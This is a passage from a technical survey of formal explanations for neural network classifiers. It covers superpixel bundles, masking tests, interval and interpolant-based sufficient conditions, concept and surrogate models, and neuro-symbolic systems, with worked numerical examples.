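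Bassan and Katz also conclude, from a set of sample images, that bundle explanations are easier to interpret. They ran both versions on images that the networks classified with high confidence, since these have smaller explanations. They then judged the bundle versions less complex and more comprehensible themselves, with no other participants. In the samples, the bundle explanations consist of solid patches, while the pixel explanations are more scattered. But the segmentation algorithm would produce solid patches for any network, so their presence is little evidence of how well a reader understands this one.

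### Explanations tested by masking or blurring

Most superpixel explanations outside the formal literature rest on a much weaker test. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) keeps some superpixels of a photograph and blurs the rest. A set of superpixels passes if the network's score for the correct class stays above 90% of its original value, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it passes. A beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates at each step, finds several minimal sets for each image. The superpixels are then named by matching them to photographs in which people have marked the parts of the object, so an explanation might be {head, wing, beak}. On average, the matching named 84% of the superpixels correctly.

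Each test takes a single run of the network, so the method works on large networks such as ResNet-50, which are too large for the proofs described so far. Grouping helps here too, because a limited number of masked images provides limited information. *The Query Channel* (2026) recovers the relevant region of a photograph of an astronaut from masked images when the photograph is divided into about 60 superpixels, but the same number of masked images is too few when the units are single pixels.

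A superpixel can pass a masking test without being a sufficient explanation. Suppose an image has two superpixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a classifier returns "lamp" if the first is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.7. The image to explain is (0.9, 0.2). If the first superpixel is kept and the second is replaced with black or mid-grey, the image becomes (0.9, 0) or (0.9, 0.5), and the label is still "lamp". Blurring the second superpixel also preserves the label, since blurring barely changes an even patch. But the classifier does not return "lamp" for (0.9, 0.8), so the first superpixel is not sufficient, and the only sufficient explanation contains both. Each masked image tests only one way of filling in the free region, and a region of 100 greyscale pixels with 256 brightness levels can be filled in 256¹⁰⁰ ways.

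A proof that covers all values of the pixels outside a set also covers every mask and blur, but a proof with a distance limit may not. At ε = 0.4, the first superpixel of the lamp image is provably sufficient, because the second can only reach 0.6. However, a white mask sets the second to 1 and changes the label, so the first superpixel fails that masking test. A set can also pass a masking test without being sufficient within the distance limit.

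In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) measured how far such tests disagree. They took the pixel sets that Anchors selects for MNIST digits and changed the remaining pixels in three ways. The label stayed the same in 97.5% of cases when an attack searched for harmful changes of up to 0.12 per pixel, in 91% when the remaining pixels were given random values, and in only 16% when they were all set to zero. Setting them to zero removes most of the digit and leaves an image unlike anything the network saw in training, even though zero is the background colour and seems the most natural choice. The 97.5% is not a proof, because an attack can miss harmful changes. It also comes from a different network and distance limit than the 25% that a verifier could confirm.

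Another weakness of the 90% rule is that a class can keep 90% of its original score without being the network's first choice. If the original score was 0.4, a masked image could score 0.37 for that class and 0.5 for another. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, checked an earlier method, SAG, which applies the same threshold to the squares of a 7-by-7 grid. On three datasets, the network would have given a different label to between 6% and 16% of SAG's explanations. Their tool, MultEX, requires the original label to come first when a single masking colour replaces all pixels outside the explanation. They contrast this with logic-based explanations, which cover all possible values of those pixels.

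Masking also does not guarantee that a sufficient set stays sufficient when it grows, a property the deletion procedure relies on. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give an example in which LIME's chosen regions keep the label "loggerhead sea turtle" while a mask hides everything else, but revealing three more regions of the original photograph changes the label to "coral reef". They propose measuring how often the label survives when up to r further regions are revealed. About 150 random samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, whatever the size of the network. *MiSS* (2026) takes a similar approach to three-dimensional scans, checking groups of neighbouring points statistically under a stated distribution of changes. These guarantees are stronger than the evidence from a single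 masked image, but they cover only the kinds of change that are sampled. In Jin and colleagues' method, each hidden region is either masked or restored and never takes a new value.

The weaker test makes explanations much smaller. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports explanations that keep 1–2% of an MNIST image, compared with the large areas in formal explanations, and presents the smaller ones as more faithful. But the two kinds of explanation have to pass different tests, so the difference in size doesn't show which is more faithful. At 1–2% of the image, eight to sixteen pixels may preserve the label on one chosen background and lose it on many others.

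Masking can still expose a fault in a large network. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 labels "racket". One of the explanations they found is a piece of the player's shorts. With the rest of the image masked, ResNet-50 labels this piece "racket" with a confidence of 0.25, slightly higher than for two pieces that include the racket itself. This is useful for a developer to know, and finding it required no proof. But the shorts were tested against a particular mask, so the result does not show that they guarantee the label in other images.

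### Where the partition comes from

The bundle theorem holds for any partition of the pixels into fixed groups, so a poor segmentation cannot make a proof false. If the segmentation algorithm ran again on every altered image, the pixels in a bundle could change during the check, and the definition would no longer apply. Besides readability, the partition affects which sets the procedure can prove sufficient, how many pixels they contain and how long the proof takes.

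A grid is the simplest partition, but it is drawn without regard to what the image shows. Chockler and colleagues warn that a rigid grid can miss explanations. MultEX starts with large random regions, splits them, and repeats this from different starting points. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), which describes the ranking method behind MultEX, notes that the first partition can affect the computed importance values, and combines twenty random partitions to reduce this effect. For medical slides and other very large images, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) begins with a 4-by-4 grid and divides a square into quarters only if masking it changes the score enough.

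Colour segmentation follows the picture more closely. The algorithm SLIC, for example, clusters pixels into superpixels by colour and position. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that such algorithms do not use the network, and find that averaging importance scores within superpixels makes the maps from two separately trained networks more alike. This is useful for studying the data, but someone debugging one of the networks may need to see the differences that averaging removes.

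The third option is to take the groups from the network itself. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, cluster the values that an image produces in a network's layers, which groups pixels the network treats alike. In a photograph of a person in front of a car, clustering the values from a network with no class for people put the person and the car's wheels in the same segment, whereas SLIC had drawn boundaries around parts of the person. The result depends on the layers, the number of clusters and the random starting point of the clustering. For example, with ten clusters instead of five, the person gets a separate segment. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024) notes that such clusters can also join regions that do not touch. The bundle theorem allows this because it doesn't require bundles to be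 connected. None of these choices affects whether a proof is valid, but two people who choose different layers could prove different explanations of the same decision.

Experiments with masking suggest that the partition has a large effect. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared more than 300 combinations of techniques on 1,000 photographs. The choice between a grid and SLIC affected the quality score more than the choice of formula for calculating importance, which most papers in the field concentrate on. The score itself depends on masking, so it does not show which partition would be best for proofs.

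In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many documents in the dataset carry a printed identification code that reveals their type, and earlier research had found that networks rely on these codes for 25–50% of their predictions. When the units were boxes from a text-recognition program, the code ranked first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because the superpixels had merged the small code with the surrounding paper. The comparison favours the text boxes, since the 15 documents are the ones on which they did best, but the code's ranking first in a quarter of the documents fits the earlier findings.

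If changing such a code alone can change the label, every formal explanation must include the bundle containing it, however much blank paper is in that bundle. The code therefore could not fall in a ranking. But the reader would see a patch of margin with a code somewhere in it, and would need the second pass over single pixels to learn which part mattered.

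## Logical predicates over inputs and neurons

Grouping pixels changes the units but not what an explanation can state about them, which is still only that unit i keeps its value. Logic offers many other statements. A predicate is a statement that is true of some inputs and false of others, such as "x₁ is at least 0.3" or "x₂ is no larger than x₁ + x₃". A predicate φ is a **sufficient condition** for the label c of an input v if φ is true of v and

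for every x in X: if φ(x) is true, then f(x) = c.

A sufficient explanation is the special case in which φ is a list of fixed values. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Sharygina, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) presents the older methods as instances of one such general definition.

Take a classifier on two numbers between 0 and 1 that gives a positive decision when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The input to explain is (0.4, 0.5), which scores 1.3. Fixing x₁ alone is not enough, because (0.4, 0) scores 0.8. Fixing x₂ alone is not enough either, because (0, 0.5) scores 0.5. An explanation made of fixed values must therefore include both. Intervals and inequalities cover far more:

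| Sufficient condition | Share of all inputs covered |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5 | a single point |
| x₁ ≥ 0.3 and x₂ ≥ 0.4 | 42% |
| 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 75%, which is every positive input |

The pair of intervals is sufficient because the lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 1. The full inequality covers every positive case, but it only restates the classifier. This matters little with two inputs because the classifier is short enough to read. For a network with thousands of neurons, the equivalent formula is the network itself, which is too large for the reader to follow.

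This is the trade-off between generality, meaning how much of the input space a condition covers, and readability, meaning how easily a person can understand it. Someone can read a box one feature at a time, but they have to consider the features in a multi-feature inequality together.

### Intervals

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from a minimal explanation and replace each fixed value with a set of values. The set is an interval for a numerical feature and a list for a categorical feature, such as "red, blue, green or black". An explanation is inflated when no set can grow while the others stay fixed.

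In one example, a student's score is the larger of two numbers: R, the mark for an optional project, and 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, where Q, X and H are the quiz, exam and homework marks out of 10. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 gets a B, and one minimal explanation is "Q = 5 and R = 8". The inflated version is "Q is between 0 and 6.6, and R is between 7 and 8.8". The range for Q shows that a lower quiz mark would make no difference but a much higher one could lift the grade to an A, which is why the explanation includes Q. The bounds are slightly cautious because the search moves in steps of 0.2.

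The order of the features matters here too. In the two-number example, widening x₁ first gives x₁ ≥ 0.25 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, which covers 37.5% of the inputs. Widening x₂ first gives x₁ ≥ 0.4 and x₂ ≥ 0.2, which covers 48%. The input scores 0.3 above the threshold, and all the intervals share that margin, so the feature widened first can use all of it.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and it averaged about seven seconds per explanation across 38 datasets. Trees compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so there are only finitely many intervals to try. Neural networks have no such list, so Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, use a solver to find the nearest value of a feature at which the label can change, and end the interval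 just short of it. Their Twostep method first widens each interval only part of the way and then makes a second pass, which leaves some of the margin for later features. In the two-number example, starting with x₁ and widening halfway on the first pass gives x₁ ≥ 0.2875 and x₂ ≥ 0.425. This box covers 41% of the inputs, compared with 37.5% when x₁ is widened as far as possible before x₂.

They measured generality by counting how many records in a dataset each explanation covers. The networks had one hidden layer with as many neurons as there were features. On a dataset of 1,372 banknotes with four features, Twostep raised the average from 25 notes to 34. But on the five datasets with 13 to 34 features, the average was between 1.00 and 1.07 records, so almost every explanation covered only the record it explained. A few hundred records are spread thinly over so many dimensions, so these counts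 do not prove that the boxes are tiny. The shared margin still gives a reason to expect narrow intervals, since if 30 features have equal weight and split the margin evenly, each interval gets a thirtieth of it.

### Formulas taken from a proof

A box fits a slanted boundary badly, and a better fit requires predicates that relate features to each other. There are infinitely many such predicates to search through. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, avoid the search by extracting one from a proof, using a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1957. Suppose that two statements A and B cannot both be true. There is then a third statement I, called an interpolant, such that

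- A implies I,
- I and B cannot both be true, and
- I mentions only variables that A and B have in common.

Labbaf and colleagues take A to be "the input is v". B describes the network's arithmetic and adds that the label is not c. The two contradict each other because the network gives v the label c. Only B mentions the neurons, so the interpolant can mention only the input features. A implies the interpolant, so it is true of v, and no input that satisfies it can get another label. The interpolant is therefore a sufficient condition for the label c, and they call it a space explanation.

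In the two-number example, the interpolant comes from a proof that A, "x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5", contradicts B, "2x₁ + x₂ < 1". The solver doubles the first equation in A and adds the second, which gives 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.3. The proof uses only the fact that this sum is at least 1.3, so the interpolant is 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3. It leaves out the individual values and covers 60% of the inputs. An algorithm that works from B's side of the proof returns 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 instead, and another picks a threshold in between. In a real network, the proof also has separate cases for which ReLU neurons pass their input on, and the interpolant joins the inequalities from these cases with "and" and "or".

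Relations between features can cover much more than boxes do. Labbaf and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes three inputs between 0 and 4 and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

An input belongs to class 1 when h₁ ≥ 4h₂. The input (1,1,3) does, because it gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0. The condition x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ is sufficient for class 1 because it keeps h₂ at zero, and it covers 83% of all inputs. The paper's program finds a similar formula. Widening intervals in the order x₂, x₁, x₃ instead gives the box x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3, with x₂ free. This box covers 24% of all inputs and cannot be widened further.

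### Space Explanations in practice

Labbaf and colleagues tested their program on three trained networks. One predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical indicators and has a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. Another sorts people into seven obesity levels using 15 features and has hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons. The third classifies MNIST digits and has one hidden layer of 200 neurons. An explanation took about 0.04 seconds for the heart network, 0.3 seconds for the obesity network and 10 seconds for a digit. The choice of interpolation algorithm greatly affected the resulting explanation but hardly changed these times. The most cautious algorithm returned the original input. The most permissive one produced formulas with an average of 67,331 inequalities for a digit, compared with 209 for three others.

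On the heart network, they also computed minimal explanations and interval explanations:

| Method | Conditions in the explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal explanation | 8.1 | 38% | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Intervals | 9.3 | 79% | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation | 51 | 100% | 1 | 0.04 s |

Interpolation is fast because it needs only one proof, which is easy because A gives every input a definite value. However, the resulting formula is more than five times as long, and it does not always cover everything that the intervals do. Labbaf and colleagues compared the two regions for the same patient and found that they overlapped but neither contained the other. Their interval program also limited the number of widening attempts, so allowing more attempts might have produced larger boxes. Interpolation can start from an interval explanation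 instead of a single input, and the result then covers strictly more than the intervals did.

Much of the formula's length is unnecessary. Labbaf and colleagues removed inequalities for as long as the rest remained sufficient, as the deletion procedure does with pixels. For one of the interpolation algorithms, this cut the heart formulas from 51 inequalities to about 4 and took 17 seconds per formula. Removing a condition from a list joined by "and" allows more inputs to satisfy the formula, so the shorter formula is also more general. Generality and readability conflict only once no more inequalities can be removed. On the obesity and MNIST networks, though, the full reduction did not finish within the two hours allowed for each dataset. Even four inequalities can be hard to read if each one combines many of the 13 indicators.

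The program can produce a more readable explanation by varying only two features and holding the rest at the patient's values. One such explanation shows a high risk of heart attack as age rises and blood pressure falls. A doctor could check this relation against medical knowledge, but the proof covers only people who match the patient on the other 11 indicators.

The program also scales differently from VeriX, which makes a query for each pixel. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 by 10 pixels to 50 by 50, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while interpolation's barely changed. Adding hidden layers slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX.

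### Conditions on hidden neurons

Depth is a problem because the solver may have to consider very many combinations of active and inactive ReLU neurons (inactive neurons return zero). Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce this number by fixing some or all of the neurons in the state they have at v. The explanation then includes the condition that these neurons stay in that state. In the three-input network, h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive at (1,1,3), which adds the conditions 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. A condition on a neuron is therefore also a condition on the inputs used to compute it. Kolárik and colleagues prove that the combined explanation holds for the original network, not just for the version with fixed neurons.

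The experiments used image classifiers with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The 2025 method always timed out by the fourth layer. Fixing every neuron worked well on traffic signs but timed out on the deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A hybrid version was usually the fastest or second fastest. It finds an adversarial example close to v and does not fix the neurons whose state differs between the two images, since they are likely to matter at the boundary.

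In tests on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the explanations with every neuron fixed covered everything that those with no neuron fixed did, even though the extra conditions would be expected to make them narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises more easily when it does not have to handle many separate cases. They made this comparison only on small networks, because checking whether one formula covers another takes a lot of computation.

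The formula for a single explanation can also take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. Kolárik and colleagues reply that other programs can turn such a formula into a picture within seconds, for instance by finding how dark a digit can become while the explanation still covers it. But that picture is only one of the images the explanation covers, and it does not show what they all have in common. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, acknowledge that people find logical explanations hard to read, and apply geometric methods to help. Nobody will read a formula this large, so it is useful mainly for having a program check whether it covers a particular image.

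In a separate experiment, Kolárik and colleagues look for simple statements about every layer, such as "neuron 3 in layer 2 is at most 0.7". The statements must be true at v, those for each layer must imply those for the next, and the final statements must guarantee the label. This would give a proven explanation in terms of neurons, with a visible chain of reasons. So far the method has worked only on the medical networks; it timed out on every image dataset.

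### Bayesian interpolants

McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, had earlier used hidden neurons as the vocabulary, with statistics in place of proof. In this method A is "the input is this image", and B is "the network's label is 7". The user chooses a vocabulary V, typically the activations of one hidden layer, which are the numbers that its neurons output. A Bayesian interpolant is a predicate I over V such that

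P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α.

Here P(B | I) is the probability of B given that I is true, and α is a chosen level of certainty, such as 0.98.

When A specifies an exact image, P(I | A) ≥ α is no weaker than "A implies I", because the image determines all the activations and I is therefore either true or false of it. McMillan instead weakens the step from I to the label. A logical interpolant guarantees the label for every input that satisfies I, whereas a Bayesian interpolant considers only images that resemble the dataset and, when α is 0.98, allows up to 2% of those satisfying I to get a different label. An attacker could therefore construct an image that satisfies I but gets the label 3, and the explanation would still qualify as a Bayesian interpolant. Ignoring unrealistic images does help to keep the explanation short. The true probabilities are unknown, so McMillan estimates them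 from a sample.

McMillan's explanations are lists of bounds, such as "unit 42 is at most 0.2 and unit 76 is at least 3.5". For each unit in the layer, the algorithm finds the tightest bound that is true of the image being explained and of at least 55% of the images with the same label. It keeps the bound with the highest precision, which is the share of images satisfying the bound that have the label. It then adds more bounds, relaxing the 55% requirement a little each time, until precision reaches 98%.

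The test network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 98.2% accuracy, and the vocabulary was the 4,732 units of one layer. Across 1,000 images, explanations used about 3.3 bounds on average, and their precision on new images was about 98%. For ten images of the digit 7, the average explanation was true of 12% of the images that the network labels 7, so it described only one way of writing the digit.

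Bounds on hidden units mean little to a reader, so McMillan repeated the process one step further back. Each unit in the layer depends on a 4-by-4 patch of pixels, and the algorithm looks for bounds on those pixels that predict the bound on the unit. The resulting explanations used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. For a 7, they typically pick out the sharp corner at the upper right and the dark area around it. Both steps together took 2.8 seconds. On 40,000 images the algorithm had not used, precision was 99.6%. This figure excludes the 51% of explanations that were not true of any of those images, because their precision could not be measured.

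VeriX's explanations are much longer, at 181 pixels on its small MNIST network, but as with the masking tests, most of the difference comes from the weaker guarantee on McMillan's explanations. McMillan also warns that these explanations are statistical, not causal. A unit may appear in one because its activation correlates with the label, even if the network does not use that unit afterwards. A proven minimal explanation cannot include such a unit, because letting its value vary would never change the label.

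### When a vocabulary is rich enough

Some vocabularies cannot express any sufficient condition for a decision, however long the formula. McMillan requires the truth of a formula to depend only on its vocabulary, so that if two inputs have the same values for everything in V, a formula over V is true of both or of neither. This leads to a simple test. Let u(x) be the list of values that the items in V take on input x. If the language can state exact values, V can express a sufficient condition for the label c of v exactly when

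for every x in X: if u(x) = u(v), then f(x) = c.

If some x has the same values as v but a different label, every formula over V that is true of v is also true of x, so none is sufficient. If there is no such x, the statement that all the values are the same as at v is sufficient. A verifier can check whether such an x exists with one query. In terms of Craig's theorem, the query checks whether "the values are u(v)" contradicts "the label is not c", because an interpolant exists only if they contradict each other.

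If V contains only x₁ in the two-number example, the input (0.4, 0.5) fails the test, because (0.4, 0) has the same x₁ and a negative label. The input (0.6, 0.5) passes, because x₁ = 0.6 already brings the score to 1.2. The same vocabulary can therefore be adequate for one decision but not for another. A vocabulary can also be inadequate even if it includes information from every feature. If V contains only the sum x₁ + x₂, then (0.4, 0.5) fails, because (0, 0.9) has the same sum and a negative label. Narrowing the range of inputs that the guarantee covers can make a vocabulary adequate. For (0.4, 0.5), if x₂ may change by at most 0.3, the score at x₁ = 0.4 never falls below 1, so x₁ alone is enough.

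The full set of pixels always passes, and so does a complete hidden layer if the whole computation runs through it, because the network then computes the label from that layer's activations alone. But fixing all 4,732 activations in McMillan's layer, though it would guarantee the label, might cover hardly any images besides the original. A few units from the layer may fail, and so may a list of named concepts or of symbols that a network recognises in the input. Two photographs can match on every concept in a list and still get different labels, in which case no statement in those concepts can guarantee either photograph's label.

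## When a proof about higher-level units covers the whole network

In some networks, the head h receives only the values of the higher-level units from the encoder g. A verifier can then work on the head alone, which is usually much smaller than the encoder, and what it proves also holds for the whole network.

### The conditions and the proof

Let Z be the set of all combinations of values that the units could have on paper, whether or not any input produces them. Let φ be a condition on the units, such as "unit 1 has the value 'red light'". Suppose that

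- for every x in X: f(x) = h(g(x)), and
- for every z in Z: if φ(z) is true, then h(z) = c.

It follows that

for every x in X: if φ(g(x)) is true, then f(x) = c.

Take any input x for which φ(g(x)) is true. The combination g(x) belongs to Z, so the proof about the head covers it and h(g(x)) = c. Since f(x) = h(g(x)), the network gives x the label c.

The argument assumes only that the encoder's output belongs to Z, so the verifier doesn't need to analyze the encoder's parameters, even if there are a hundred million of them. The guarantee covers every image in which the encoder detects a red light, but not any image in which it misses one.

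Both conditions can fail in practice. Canizales and colleagues' concept explanations fail the second, because their check covers edited versions of one image's representation, not every combination in Z. The first fails when the head has another source of information. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) contrasts concept bottleneck models, which predict the label from concepts alone, with sidechannel models, which also use other information computed from the input. Designers add the sidechannel because a short list of concepts limits accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) lists several such designs, including one that appends extra unlabelled activations to the concepts.

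Suppose a head takes two concepts, a and b, each 0 or 1, and a sidechannel value r between −1 and 1. It gives a positive label when 2a + b + r ≥ 2. For an image with a = 1, b = 1 and r = 0, if a proof holds r at 0, a = 1 alone is sufficient for the positive label, since the score is at least 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. But another image with a = 1 can have b = 0 and r = −1, which gives a score of 1 and a negative label. The proof therefore has to let r vary along with the free concepts. The explanation then needs both a = 1 and b = 1, which together guarantee a score of at least 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. If r could fall to −2, no statement about the two concepts would guarantee the positive label.

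The head may also see more about a unit than the explanation mentions. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study systems in which networks recognise symbols and pass their probabilities to a set of logical rules. In their driving example, one network looks for a red light and a car in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The system computes the probability that the rules are satisfied as

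(1 − P(car)) × (1 − P(red light)) × P(accelerate) + P(brake),

and treats a result above 0.5 as a pass. Suppose the networks report probabilities of 0.1 for a car, 0.1 for a red light and 0.9 for accelerating. The result is 0.83. If the first two probabilities rise to 0.4, the most likely symbols are still "no car", "no red light" and "accelerate", but the result falls to 0.42. An explanation that names only the most likely symbols therefore cannot be sufficient, although an explanation with bounds on the probabilities can.

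### Combinations that no input produces

A proof over all of Z may have to rule out combinations that never occur. This does not make the proof wrong, but it can make the explanation longer than necessary. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two concepts:

c₁ = "x₁ and x₂ are both 1" and c₂ = "x₁ or x₂ is 1".

The head gives a positive label only when both concepts are true. The input to explain is (1,1), for which they are.

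| c₁ | c₂ | Label from the head | Inputs that produce this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | positive | (1,1) |
| true | false | negative | none |
| false | true | negative | (1,0) and (0,1) |
| false | false | negative | (0,0) |

Over all four combinations, c₁ is not sufficient, because the second row has a negative label, and neither is c₂, because the third row does too. The only minimal explanation is {c₁, c₂}. But no input makes c₁ true and c₂ false, so in the whole network c₁ guarantees the positive label by itself.

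The same problem affects contrastive explanations more. Over all four combinations, {c₂} is a contrastive explanation, because making c₂ false while c₁ stays true would change the label. No input produces that combination, so {c₂} is not a contrastive explanation for the network. Sufficient explanations transfer from the head to the network because a claim about every combination stays true when some combinations are impossible. A contrastive explanation claims only that some combination changes the label, so it transfers only if an actual input produces that change.

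The remedy is to check only the possible combinations. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, do this by treating the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. They give every impossible input the label they are trying to explain, then run an existing algorithm on the modified classifier. In the example above, this changes the second row to positive. The head then returns a positive label whenever c₁ is true, and the algorithm finds {c₁}. Gorji and Rubin show that giving impossible inputs the opposite label leads to the longest explanations.

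They also prove that every explanation that is minimal without the constraint contains one that is minimal with it. In one of their examples, a company interviews a student who took artificial intelligence and probability but not logic. Without constraints, the only minimal explanation for the interview contains all three facts. With the constraint that probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, the explanation can leave probability out.

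*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on tabular data. The researchers extracted rules from each training set, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the status is 'married'", and then excluded every combination of feature values that broke a rule. The figures below are the average sizes of the smallest explanations for binarised neural networks, whose weights have only two possible values.

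| Dataset | Sufficient explanation, without and with rules | Contrastive explanation, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 → 3.00 features | 1.40 → 2.15 features |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 → 2.79 | 1.19 → 1.30 |
| Lending | 4.36 → 2.49 | 1.35 → 1.90 |

Contrastive explanations get larger because some features can only change together. In one example, changing a man's marital status from separated to married would change the predicted income, but the rules don't allow a married man to have the relationship "not in family", so both features have to change.

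The shorter explanations depend on the rules being true. Rules extracted from the training data held for about 99% of the test data on average, so the guarantee does not cover the real people who break them. Yu and colleagues provide a procedure that lists the rules an explanation relied on, so a reader can reject any rule that seems doubtful. When a network computes the concepts, a verifier can sometimes prove the rule itself. To prove that c₁ implies c₂, it checks whether any input makes c₁ true and c₂ false. If none does, the shorter explanation is guaranteed for every input. This check has to include the encoder, but one proof can serve every later explanation that uses the rule.

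Excluding impossible combinations can also produce explanations that contain only concepts the head doesn't use. For example, a head over the same two concepts might return a positive label exactly when c₁ is true. At the input (0,0), both concepts are false and the label is negative. The set {c₂} is a minimal explanation, because c₂ can be false only if c₁ is false too. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be very many of them. In one of their examples, a classifier uses a single feature, but a constraint ties that feature to how many of the others are present. With 21 features, one decision has 184,756 minimal explanations that don't include the feature the classifier uses.

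Their solution is to discard any explanation whose possible inputs are all covered by another explanation that covers more. "c₁ is false" covers three of the four inputs and "c₂ is false" covers only one of those three, so {c₁} remains. Cooper and Amgoud find that this makes explanations considerably harder to compute. They also consider checking only a sample of the possible inputs, which takes less computation, but an explanation found this way may fail on inputs outside the sample.

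### When the higher-level model only approximates the network

Most networks do not compute their labels from a short list of readable units. A common workaround is to fit a simpler model s, called a surrogate, that uses such units and usually gives the same label as the network. An explanation proved for s may fail for the network wherever the two disagree.

Suppose they disagree on a share δ of inputs drawn from some distribution, and let P(φ) be the share of inputs that match the explanation. The proof shows that s gives the label c to every match. The network can therefore give a match another label only if it disagrees with s there, so

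P(f(x) ≠ c among inputs that match φ) ≤ δ / P(φ).

With 97% agreement, δ is 0.03. If 5% of inputs match the explanation, the bound is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 300 produce a disagreement and 500 match the explanation, and all 300 could be among the 500. When P(φ) is no larger than δ, the explanation could be wrong for every input that matches it.

*ReasonX* (2026) uses a surrogate decision tree with at most three levels of questions, which agreed with a larger model on 92.1% of held-out data. A rule that matches 20% of people could therefore fail for up to 39.5% of those people, and the bound is useless for rules that match fewer than 7.9% of people. Deeper trees agree with the model more often, but their rules are longer and usually match fewer inputs, so the bound may not improve.

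This worst case can hold for one rule but not for all of them. Each input follows exactly one path through a decision tree, so the paths' failure rates, weighted by the share of inputs that follow each, average exactly δ. If δ is 3%, a path that covers 5% of inputs and fails on 60% of them accounts for all the disagreement, and the other paths never fail. A user who knows only δ can't tell which of these paths they have been given.

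It is therefore better to measure agreement separately for each explanation. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) counted, for each rule, the matching examples that the original model labelled differently. If the rule and the model agree on 300 random matches, their rate of disagreement is below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) instead searches for a box around the input in which a surrogate is statistically guaranteed to be faithful. In one test, a feature had no influence in the surrogate. The box was generally long in the direction of that feature when this was also true of the original model and much shorter when it was not, although the box was small for one test point even where the surrogate was right. Both methods depend on how the inputs are sampled, so neither protects against an attacker who looks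 for the exceptions.

Proofs about a surrogate also hold for the original network without exception if the surrogate outputs ranges that always contain the original network's scores. The smaller networks that Bassan and colleagues build by merging neurons have this property. Their explanations remain valid for the original network but may not be minimal, for much the same reason as with impossible combinations: the ranges include scores that the original network never produces, and an explanation must hold for those scores too, which can require extra pixels. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, explanations averaged 507 pixels for a network reduced to 10% of its neurons and 286 for one reduced to 50%. Adding neurons back only where a proof failed brought the average down to 204.

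### Systems that combine a network with a program

A neuro-symbolic system needs no surrogate because its designers already divide it into a neural network that recognises symbols, such as handwritten digits, and a program that applies explicit rules to them. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers systems in which the network assigns a symbol to each of n separate images and the program computes the decision from these symbols. The method first finds a minimal set of symbols that guarantees the decision. For each symbol in that set, it then finds a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network will assign that symbol to its image. All of these pixels together form the hierarchical explanation.

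Their example compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and asks whether the first is greater. Call the digits of the first number a₁, a₂ and a₃, and those of the second b₁, b₂ and b₃. The program returns "yes" when

4a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ > 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃.

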